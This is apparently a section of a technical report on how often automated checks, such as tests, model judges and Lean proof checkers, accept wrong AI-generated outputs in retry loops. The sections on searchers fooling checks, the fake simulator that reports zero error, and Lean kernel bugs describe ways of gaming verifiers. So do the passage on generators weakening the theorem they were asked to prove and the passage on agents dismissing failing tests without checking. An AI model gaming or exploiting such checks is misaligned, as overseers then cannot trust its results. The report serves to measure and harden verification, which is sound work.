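These figures are shares of tasks on which a search succeeded, not values of f. A generator trying to solve the task may almost never write the patch that the searcher found. Rajan also examined 873 passing patches that an agent wrote while trying to fix bugs, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. The share is 6.4% if two reviewers must both call a patch wrong, and 10.5% if either one is enough. The search results matter more when the generator receives feedback or trains against the check, because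 both can push it towards outputs like the ones the searcher found.

A failed search does not put a general limit on f, because the 3/n bound requires a random sample of the wrong candidates that the generator will produce, and a searcher chooses which candidates to try. If 600 independent attempts to fool a check on one task all fail, this searcher, with this prompt and budget, succeeds less than about 0.5% of the time on that task. Another model may succeed more often by using a trick that the first never tries.

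Rajan's results depended heavily on the searcher. Each run of Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks, but the three runs together succeeded on 35, including six on which only one run succeeded. A single run of Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on at least 17 of the 38 tasks that Sonnet 4 failed. Without the excerpt from the developers' fix, Sonnet 5.5's average success rate dropped from 57.8% to 32.0%.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found no false acceptances by its strict checks in ten runs and gives a 95% interval from zero to zero, which is too narrow. The part on code used 100 wrong programs per run, so a single run cannot rule out a false acceptance rate of 3%. The programs also came from a fixed pool of templates, so more runs would not reveal kinds of error missing from the pool.

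When a search finds a way to fool a check, teams can repair the check and search again. Rajan cites a system that reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at fooling the checks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%. The system's paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), calls its "robust" label for a repaired check "an empirical stopping outcome rather than a security guarantee".

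### Looking for errors in outputs that passed

Another kind of search starts with an output that has already passed and looks for a test it fails. In *TestJack*, an auditing agent sets up three copies of the code: one unpatched, one with the model's patch and one with a reference solution. The agent breaks the task description into requirements and notes which ones the existing tests don't cover. It then inspects the patch for defects, using mutants and unexecuted code as clues, and writes a test for each suspected defect. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the model's patch fails it. Finally, a second agent judges from the task description whether the test checks something the task required.

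The audit covered 4,487 passing outputs on five benchmarks, from models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, and refuted 1,545 of them. The last column of the table estimates f from the paper's counts, assuming that the audit's verdicts are right and that every output that failed the original tests was wrong.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Refuted | Share of passes refuted | Estimated f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
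| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |
| All | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 26% |

The share of passes that were wrong varies sevenfold, but the estimated f is about a quarter on every benchmark. Agents solved more of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified than in DeepSWE, so there were fewer wrong patches for its tests to let through, but its tests do not appear to be much stronger. The true f is higher if the original tests rejected some correct patches or the audit missed some wrong ones, and lower if some of the refutations are mistaken.

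Different audits of the same benchmark can produce very different error rates. Rajan reports that a model review judged 12 of 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches wrong, or 0.9%, compared with 43.5% in *TestJack*. The audits may have covered different patches, but their standards probably differ too. *TestJack* runs new tests against each patch and can count it as wrong for breaking a requirement that the task only implies. A published error rate is therefore hard to use unless readers know what the auditors counted as wrong.

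*TestJack*'s treatment of implied requirements is debatable. If more than half of the models ignore such a requirement, *TestJack* classes it as ambiguous and does not refute patches for breaking it. This avoids blaming models for a vague task, but *TestJack* concedes that models may also skip a requirement that is clear. A retry loop is especially likely to accept an error that most models make and no test covers.

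A cheaper version audits a few randomly chosen passes per task and runs every successful test on the other passes for that task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at 15.4% of the cost. However, the full audit agreed with only about half of the cheaper version's refutations, which the paper attributes mainly to vague task descriptions. SWE-ABS, which writes its extra tests before seeing any agent's patch, found 9.9% of the full audit's refutations, so it helps to look at the patches before writing the tests. Both versions of *TestJack* need a reference solution, so a team can use them only on tasks that have already been solved.

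### Comparing candidates with each other

Even without a reference solution, a team can compare the accepted programs with each other. If every input has only one right output and two programs give different outputs for the same valid input, at least one of the programs is wrong.

Ma and colleagues trained a model to find inputs that make two programs for the same programming contest problem produce different outputs. The model receives the problem and both programs, can run the programs, and writes a short program that generates a test input. In the final stage of training, it earned a reward of 1 if the two outputs differed, 0 if they matched, and −1 if the input broke the problem's rules.

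To compare the trained model's inputs with random ones, the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and chose the one that most often agreed with the largest group. On the hard problems in OJBench, a contest benchmark, a solution chosen at random from a large Qwen model was correct 9.9% of the time. Voting on random inputs raised this to 24.7%, and voting on the trained model's inputs raised it to 44.0%.

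The search also found a wrong program that a benchmark had accepted. The problem asks for the highest score from repeatedly removing neighbouring pairs of numbers from a list. For one list of seven numbers, one accepted program returned 159 and another returned 167. The program that returned 167 did not properly enforce the rule that removed pairs must be neighbours.

Disagreements between accepted candidates give a lower bound on the share that are wrong. If 10% of random pairs of accepted candidates disagree on some input, each of those pairs contains at least one wrong candidate, so at least 5% of accepted candidates are wrong. The true share may be much higher, because two candidates with the same mistake agree.

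In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), coding agents wrote up to 50 inputs for each of 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. The researchers ran up to 200 accepted submissions per problem on these inputs and confirmed that 589 submissions, spread over 74 problems, were wrong. That is at least 2.8% of the accepted submissions in the sample.

### Checks that reject too much, or nothing

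A team also needs to measure the true acceptance rate, because a check can reach an f of zero by rejecting everything. In one batch of checks that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Yin and colleagues, about a third rejected everything.

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) audited the hidden checks for their own benchmark, in which agents restore old software or rebuild engineering programs from specifications. They found 28 defects, of which 24 made the checks reject correct work and 2 made them accept wrong work. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model.

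Solving each case with the method that the specification prescribed exposed some of the overly strict checks. Four of the error tolerances were too tight for that method to meet. In another task, three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the reference answer, because the reference used a scale factor that the specification never defined. Agreement between models is only a reason to investigate, because in a different case four models agreed on a figure that differed from the reference, and the reference was right.

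One of the two lenient checks gave full marks to any program that passed at least 90% of its cases, so a circuit-design program got full marks even though one of its 13 circuits was provably wrong. The other check, for a fluid simulator, relied on the program to report its own error. A 134-line program that simulated nothing got full marks by copying formulas from the specification and always reporting an error of zero. The check should have calculated the error from the program's results.

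The audit may have missed more lenient defects than strict ones. When a good model fails, someone is likely to look for the reason, but a wrong output that passes looks like a success, so finding the defect that let it through usually takes a deliberate search.

Of the 13 deployed checks that Xu examined on the program-building agent, three never rejected a build, and two of those three were meant to detect blank screens. The detector that missed all 90 blank builds in a labelled set catches at most 3.3% of blank screens, by the same 3/n calculation, so its f for this fault is at least 96.7%. Changing the detector's threshold would not fix it, because the brightness of blank and acceptable screens overlaps too much.

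Three other checks rejected at least 96% of both broken and acceptable builds. After correcting for the number of checks tested, only two of the 13 rejected broken builds significantly more often than acceptable ones. The better of these, which looks for script errors, rejected 27% of the broken builds and 5% of the acceptable ones, so on its own it would accept 73% of broken builds. Xu counted a build as broken if a model judge had failed it or a user had complained, so some of these labels may be wrong. The blank-screen result does not depend on those labels, because people labelled the builds from screenshots. Running the detector on ten blank builds before deployment would have revealed the problem.

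## Combining checks whose mistakes overlap

Since no single check catches everything, teams usually run several and accept a candidate only if it passes them all. Suppose two checks each have a false acceptance rate (f) of 5%. Multiplying the rates suggests that the pair accepts only 0.25% of wrong candidates, or one in 400, but this holds only if the checks' mistakes are independent.

Multiplying is valid only if the checks are independent given a wrong candidate. This means that a wrong candidate that has fooled the first check is no more likely than any other wrong candidate to fool the second. The formula that always holds is:

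f of the pair = f of the first check × share of its false acceptances that the second check also accepts

Suppose two checks each accept 50 of 1,000 wrong candidates, including 40 that both accept. The pair's f is then 4%. The second check rejects 95% of all wrong candidates, but only 10 of the 50 that the first check accepts. On a task the generator cannot solve, a loop with ten attempts accepts a wrong output 40% of the time with one check and 34% of the time with the pair. If the two checks' mistakes were independent, the pair's rate would be 2.5%.

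The second check also rejects some correct candidates. In this example, it removes a fifth of the wrong candidates that passed the first check. If it also removes a fifth of the correct candidates that passed, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong stays the same.

Mistakes can overlap even if the checks share nothing but the tasks. Suppose that on one task in ten, two checks each independently accept a random half of the wrong candidates, and that on all other tasks both reject every wrong candidate. Each check has an average f of 5%. On the difficult tasks the pair accepts a quarter of wrong candidates, so its average f is 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the two checks' averages. In general, if two checks have the same f on each task and are independent within it, the pair's average f is the square of their average f plus the variance of f across tasks. Multiplying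 the averages is therefore correct only if f is the same on every task, and f varies greatly between real tasks.

### Programs that failed together

Safety engineers faced the same problem in N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write versions of the same program and the system uses the output that most versions produce. The method assumes that these versions rarely fail on the same input.

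Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

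Six of the versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give a rate of 7 in 10,000 for single versions and 4 in 100,000 for groups of three that vote. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed on about 1.5 inputs in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 400.

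The reply addresses criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment's student programmers followed too casual a process, that there were too few acceptance tests, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, in which only one pair of identical faults was found among the 82 removed before acceptance.

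Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments for which failure rates were available. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The critics had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group later tested this with 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own and, like Knight and Leveson, rejected independence.

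Knight and Leveson's critics argued that voting gives a wrong result only if most versions make similar errors, because otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed, which is right for a missile defence system. The objection matters more for a retry loop than it did in the original debate, because when the loop compares a candidate with a second program, it just rejects the candidate if the two disagree. The loop accepts an error only if both programs give the same wrong output on every input tried, so the rate of joint failures is an upper limit on the rate of undetected failures. The two rates are equal if the output is only yes or no, because two wrong answers are then always the same.

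### When more judges don't help

Model judges also make overlapping mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge chosen at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If every judge had erred independently at the average rate, that share would have been about 15%.

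A majority vote makes the judges' usual verdict more likely. If a wrong answer has a 70% chance of fooling a randomly chosen judge, a majority of nine judges chosen this way accepts it 90% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the majority accepts it only 10% of the time. Compared with using a single judge, voting therefore catches more of the wrong answers that fool a minority of judges but lets through more of those that fool most of them.

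The vote also changes how many correct answers pass. Let F₁ and T₁ be the shares of wrong and correct answers that one call accepts, and F₉ and T₉ the shares that a majority of nine calls accepts. Iyengar proves that, on a given task, voting raises the accepted error share exactly when

F₉/F₁ > T₉/T₁

On MATH-500, calling the judge nine times per answer instead of once multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.052 and that of correct answers by 1.026. The odds that an accepted answer was wrong therefore rose by about 3%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose on 61% of problems, but its average across problems barely changed. The eight extra calls per answer changed the overall success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

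On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 25% and raised that of correct answers by 7%, so the odds that an accepted answer was wrong fell by about 30%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell on 86% of questions. Voting helped because enough of the wrong answers got past only a minority of the judges. Both cases used the same number of judges, so a team cannot tell whether voting will help without checking how the judges' errors overlap on its own tasks.

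Requiring more approvals than a simple majority can catch more wrong answers, but it also rejects more correct ones. Even a rule that required six approvals out of eight would have accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers.

### Tests an agent writes for its own code

An agent that misreads a task can build the same mistake into its program and into the tests it writes for that program.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests reveal. Ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked on 73 software features in two to ten stages, each extending the agent's earlier code. The agents could write and run their own tests but never saw the results of the hidden tests.

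The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. The hidden-test pass rate was 50.4% across all stages and 45.2% across stages that ended with the agent's tests failing. These figures imply that the agents' tests accepted about 77% of the correct code and 70% of the wrong code. The 70% leaves out errors that the tests caught along the way, since an agent usually keeps fixing its code until its tests pass. It is still the relevant figure for a retry loop, because the loop would accept the code left at the end.

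Even when an agent's checks exercised all the acceptance criteria, only 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they exercised only some. A test can address the right requirement and still expect the wrong result. The researchers examined 60 conflicts between the agents' tests and the hidden tests, and in every case the specifications or the existing code supported the hidden test.

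Agents also ignored useful warnings. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, they dismissed the failure as unrelated to their changes or present before them. They had checked this by running the test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321.

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied how agents' tests miss errors in code for finite element analysis, which simulates structures by dividing them into small pieces. Three model judges, with a fourth to settle disagreements, classified 249 runs in which an agent submitted wrong code. In 28.5% of these runs, the tests shared an error with the code. For example, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the results its tests expected, so the tests passed even though the program failed four of the five benchmark checks.

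Other weaknesses were more common, and a run could have several. In 73.1% of the runs, the tests left out relevant cases. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver then failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties that a wrong program can also satisfy. A second tester that tries different cases can therefore help, even if it understands the task no better than the first.

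The same blind spot can make a check too strict. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checks that agents had written for *VerifierBench*. In eight cases, the agent had tested its check only on solutions the check already allowed, which the researchers call "confirmatory self-testing". For example, one check for a Django task rejected valid fixes that edited `__init__.py`, and the agent had tested it only on fixes that edited other files. In the other eight, the agent submitted its check before any correct solution had passed it. The researchers chose these 16 to explain known failures, so they don't show how common the problem is.

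#### Why Claude's tests can still match people's

These results seem to conflict with Leith, who found in August 2026 that tests written by recent Claude models were no weaker than those of two mature projects written mainly by people. In Claude's project, 96.6% of tests detected an undone code change, compared with 97.7% and 95.4% in the other two. Leith's main Claude project was a real tool that Claude had built over several weeks, usually adding tests without being asked.

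Both findings can hold because they concern different uses of a test. Leith measured whether tests fail when somebody breaks code that a project has already accepted, while *FEATUREARC* measured whether passing tests show that new code is right. Suppose an agent writes the wrong median function and a test that requires 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The test fails when the agent's work is undone, so it counts as effective by Leith's measure, even though the right answer is 2.5. *FEATUREARC* also had no comparison with people testing their own new code, who may do no better.

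An agent's tests can therefore be worth keeping after a loop has accepted the agent's code, because they can catch later changes that break it. They are much weaker as evidence for accepting the code in the first place.

### Separating the builder from the verifier

An obvious response is to have someone else write the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared a builder's own tests with those of a separate verifier. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each of three small web services five times from written specifications and wrote tests for them. The same model then acted as verifier in a fresh context, without seeing the builder's reasoning or tests. It first wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the code and added more, using surviving mutants as clues.

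The researchers ran both sets of tests on 46 deliberately faulty versions of the services. The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average and the verifier's detected 95.4%, so the verifier's tests missed about a third as many. The verifier's tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's did better on one, and the two tied on the other 34. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

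The builder had mostly implemented the difficult rules correctly but had not tested them. For example, a payment request carries a key so that repeating the request does not charge the customer twice, and this key must be tied to the user, not to one login session. The builder implemented this correctly every time, but its tests never caught a faulty version that tied the key to the session.

All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so the study could not measure how often either set of tests accepts the builder's real mistakes. It also could not show whether a fresh copy of the same model would repeat a misreading of the specification, because the builder did not misread it.

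The results also show overlap in what the verifier's two sets of tests missed. Across 230 trials (46 faults, five runs each), the tests written from the specification missed the fault in 17 trials, and those added after reading the code missed it in 37. If the misses had been independent, both sets would have missed the fault in about three trials. Both missed it in ten, even though the verifier could see its first tests when it wrote the second set.

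#### The fault in the test program

After the experiment, Sion and April discovered that their own software had called every test without arguments, so tests that needed input values crashed on every program, including the correct reference version. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. In one run, the builder had replied that the test functions were "called without their arguments" and left its code unchanged.

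The flaw lowered the verifier's measured detection rate because the researchers had excluded the invalid tests. When they ran those tests properly, the verifier detected 221 of 230 faults and the builder's tests detected 196, which slightly strengthened the main conclusion.

It mattered more for decisions to release the software. The verifier's original results would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. The corrected results would still have done so in 8 of the 15, although fewer than 1% of the verifier's tests were actually wrong. A single wrong test is enough to reject a correct program, and a large suite is more likely to contain one. In a retry loop, such a test would reject every correct candidate, so only wrong ones that happen to satisfy it could pass.

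### Making the mistakes overlap less

The best check to add is the one that rejects the most wrong candidates that the existing checks accept, which may not be the one with the lowest f. Suppose the existing check accepts 50 of 1,000 wrong candidates. Check A has an f of 5% but accepts 40 of those 50, while check B has an f of 60% but accepts only 10 of them. Adding A gives the pair an f of 4%, and adding B gives it an f of 1%. A team can measure the f of each combination by running every check on the same labelled wrong candidates and counting those that pass every check in the combination.

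Evidence for using a different company's model as the verifier is mixed. When Sion and April replaced the Claude verifier with GPT-5.5, detection fell from 95.4% to 85.1%, no better than the builder's own tests. The study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens, so the drop may come from less effort or skill rather than from mixing models.

In a study by Hamdi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that Claude Fable 5.1 had to test and approve. Of the 85 approved programs, 6 were wrong, compared with 10 of 85 when the models swapped roles. When each model worked alone, with one attempt and without running any code, Astra got 15 of 85 wrong and Fable got 11 wrong. But the pairs also had feedback and many more attempts, and the researchers did not try one model in both roles, so the benefit of using two companies' models is unknown.

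Different models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on MATH problems. Mixing the two raised the share of problems solved by only 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

A tester who writes tests from the specification without seeing the code cannot copy the code's behaviour into the expected results, as models do when they write tests from buggy code. In Sion and April's study, only the tests written from the specification caught the fault in 27 trials, while only the tests added later caught it in 7. Writing tests this way also exposed questions that the specification left open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The Claude verifier raised that question in most runs when it started from the specification, and never when it started from the code.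 This method needs only a fresh context, but it does not help if the tester misreads the specification in the same way as the builder.

**Property-based tests** check a general rule on many generated inputs, so nobody has to work out the expected result for each one. For the median function, one rule is that reordering the list must not change the result, and another is that adding 10 to every number must add 10 to the median. The faulty function that takes the upper of the two middle values passes both tests. A third rule is that changing the sign of every number must change the sign of the median. The faulty function fails this test because it returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4 but −2 for −1, −2, −3, −4.

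The choice of rule therefore matters more than the number of inputs. Many of the failed agents in the finite element study had checked general properties that their wrong programs satisfied. But in one successful run, Astra checked that shifting an object's whole boundary by the same amount also shifts the points inside it. Fable's program failed this check, and Fable traced the failure to a wrong derivative and corrected it.

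**A second implementation.** Comparing the outputs of two programs also needs no expected results, and a computer can do it on millions of inputs. It works best when the second program has a different origin, such as an older version that people have used for years. For example, comparison with OpenSSH exposed the swapped fields in Philipp's verified software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made new versions cheap, which removes the main historical objection to writing several. Knight and Leveson's objection that separately written versions share mistakes still applies, and versions from one model may share more mistakes than versions from 27 students.

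Some safety systems compare two programs without voting on the right answer. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnect if two programs keep disagreeing, and Swedish railway signals, which turn red when the programs disagree. A retry loop can likewise stop and ask a person to check, since the fault may be in the second program. If it instead rejects the candidate and tries again, it will continue until a candidate agrees with the second program, even on inputs where the second program is wrong.

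## Proof checkers, exact comparisons and gaps in the specification

Comparing a candidate with a second program can reveal errors only on the inputs tested, even if there are millions. A proof checker checks an argument that covers every case. Of all the checks in use, it comes closest to making unlimited retries safe.

### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose a theorem in Lean states that the sum of two even numbers is even. We can prove this by writing the numbers as 2k and 2m, adding them to get 2k + 2m, and rewriting the sum as 2(k + m), which is even. In the finished Lean proof, every step applies a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem. The kernel, the small program at Lean's core, checks that each step is a valid application and gives exactly the claimed result, and it rejects the proof if any step fails.

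A false statement has no valid proof, so a working checker has a false acceptance rate (f) of zero for the statement it receives. The per-task risk is then zero for any number of attempts. If the statement is false, the loop reaches its cap and delivers nothing. Returning error messages to the AI is also safe, because they can't make an invalid step valid. Retries can get a wrong proof accepted only if the checker or the software around it has a fault.

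### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written, Lean-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard certain formulas are to compute. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, the permanent is likewise the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but nobody had found a similarly fast way to calculate permanents.

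Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof rules out any such shortcut built from additions and multiplications. For an n-by-n grid, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, so it eventually exceeds any polynomial in n. The result does not settle the better-known P versus NP problem, because ordinary computation may be more powerful than this kind of arithmetic.

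Anthropic's proof has about 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's, which takes a different route, has about 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Lean's kernel checks that each step follows, so nobody has to read all those lines to confirm it. But someone does have to read the theorem statement and its definitions, because the kernel cannot check whether they match the paper's claim.

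A small change in a definition could make a theorem much weaker. VP ≠ VNP concerns computations that can reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If a Lean file defined these computations without reuse, its theorem could have the same name and a valid proof, but it would rule out only a weaker kind of computation.

### What a full check involves

The same month, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line, AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, certified the proof after four checks. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly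 the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also listed the axioms, the assumptions that the proof uses without proving them, and found only the three standard ones. This matters because an author who can add an axiom can prove anything by assuming it.

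#### A false proof that two checkers accepted

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted even though it was wrong. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator explains that the fault arose because the kernel dropped some arguments without checking them when it processed certain definitions. A proof could therefore hide an invalid expression in those arguments. A separate checker called nanoda did inspect them, but a week-old version accepted the expression because of an unrelated bug. The Lean team had a fix ready one hour after receiving the report. According to Lean's release note, the bug could also be used to get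 past the comparator, a tool for checking that a proof establishes the intended theorem.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, uses the case to question the value of independent checkers. Paulson, who works on a rival proof system, knows of none that has caught an error the main kernel missed. De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because getting the proof past both checkers took two different bugs. The details support de Moura, since nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug and a current copy should have rejected the proof. But a second checker gives less protection against someone who knows both bugs, because they can write one proof that exploits them together.

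Faults outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof look valid. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof that appears with Lean's marks of approval. The proof exploits a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. Ilunga's team found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Lean now comes with four additional checkers, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its checking rules cannot lead to a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. A bug in the software that compiles or runs con-leche could still make it accept a false proof, so the Lean team also provides a version in another language, Rust, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

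Unlike gaps in a test suite, these faults are very unlikely to let through an honest but mistaken proof, because the July bug could be reached only by sending an unusual definition directly to the kernel. Allowing more honest attempts therefore adds little risk. The danger is a generator that looks for such faults. A statement with no valid proof gives it a reason to look, as the contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench* do. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. Still, AI models now find these bugs easily, so a team that allows many attempts should run several up-to-date checkers in a sandbox the agent cannot change.

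### Counting an unfinished proof as a pass

A much simpler mistake affected a published experiment with retry loops. Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets people leave part of a proof unfinished while they work on the rest. Lean compiles a file containing "sorry" with a warning, not an error, so a program that looks only for errors will count an unfinished proof as a success.

Li and Li found this problem in their comparison of fresh attempts and attempts with feedback. Their original screen had missed some of these warnings. When they corrected it and rechecked 3,197 recorded passes, 224 became failures, all from the Qwen model. The accepted error share was therefore 7%, even though the kernel had made no mistake. Eleven retry loops had stopped on these false passes, so Li and Li recorded those attempts as failures and resumed the loops.

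The error also made fresh attempts look better than they were, because only 7 of the 224 false passes came from runs in which the model could see its earlier failed proof. Correcting it narrowed the advantage of fresh attempts but did not remove it. The first audit had covered only some of the records, so Li and Li then rechecked all 7,217 remaining passes, and every one held up.

Their setup did block another way to cheat, which is to replace the theorem with an easier one. The model supplied only the body of each proof, and the checking program attached it to the original statement. But the same setup made 30 problems impossible to pass, because their statements used notation that the current Mathlib no longer supports. All 6,360 attempts at those problems failed.

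### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a team wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and has an AI write both the function and a proof that it meets a formal specification. The specification requires each number in the output to be no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers in the wrong order. The proof is valid, so the kernel correctly accepts it.

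A function that always returns the empty list is also among the easiest to prove correct. A real sorting function needs a longer proof, which can fail in more places, so the loop may well accept the empty-list function first even if the generator usually attempts a real sort.

Fixing the specification takes more than one attempt. The table shows wrong outputs that stronger versions still allow when the input list is 3, 1, 3 and the correct output is 1, 3, 3.

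| The specification requires | Wrong output it allows |
|---|---|
| Ordered output | The empty list |
| Ordered output of the same length | 0, 0, 0 |
| The above, and every input value appears in the output | 1, 1, 3 |
| Ordered output in which each value appears as often as in the input | None |

The table also shows a way to test a specification without writing proofs. A tester takes an input and its correct output, makes small changes to the output, and checks whether the specification rejects each changed version. The changes can include deleting, repeating or replacing a number. This resembles mutation testing, with the specification in place of the test suite. Any wrong output the specification accepts reveals a gap before the retry loop begins. The tester also checks that the specification accepts the correct output, because a specification that rejects it is too strict.

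Mutating the verified program can also reveal gaps in the specification, as it did in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. Changing outputs takes less work, because the tester can evaluate the specification directly instead of trying to verify each mutant, but it tests the specification only on the chosen inputs.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Mathematicians have an advantage over programmers because the theorem is usually written down before anyone translates it into Lean, but the translation can still be wrong. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A retry loop would waste its attempts trying to prove it, but would not deliver a wrong result.

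An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a faulty version that, in effect, asks for two primes whose sum minus the target is zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore count as a solution for 20, and for every even number from 6 upwards.

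All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, and it was wrong for all of them except 6. The example is artificial, but running the statement on one ordinary number, such as 20, was enough to expose the fault.

Retries favour errors of this second kind if the generator can write the statement as well as the proof. The loop rejects attempts whose statement is false or too hard to prove, which lets the generator revise the statement, but it stops when the statement is too easy. The generator may therefore prove a weaker theorem than the one it was asked to prove, even without any deliberate cheating. A team can prevent this by locking the statement before the first attempt, as Li and Li did.

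Published Lean files often prove less than a reader might assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena Project, the code for around 38 of the 290 (13%) does not state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main results, so these are not false proofs, but anyone who accepted a paper because its Lean code compiled would have falsely accepted them.

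Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar audit of a small website with 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, yet 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. Neither count is an estimate of how often formal specifications of software are faulty, but both show that extra kernels do not narrow this kind of gap.

Reading the statement can itself be a large job. The Xena Project describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to know what the theorem says. According to the post, the strongest evidence that those definitions are right is that a proof exists. This makes sense for some errors, since a definition that left a real group off the list would make the theorem false. The proof is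 weaker evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition that lets too much onto the list.

#### The proof on paper and the proof in Lean

Proving a theorem in Lean does not show that the written proof is correct, because the AI may have proved the theorem differently in Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof.

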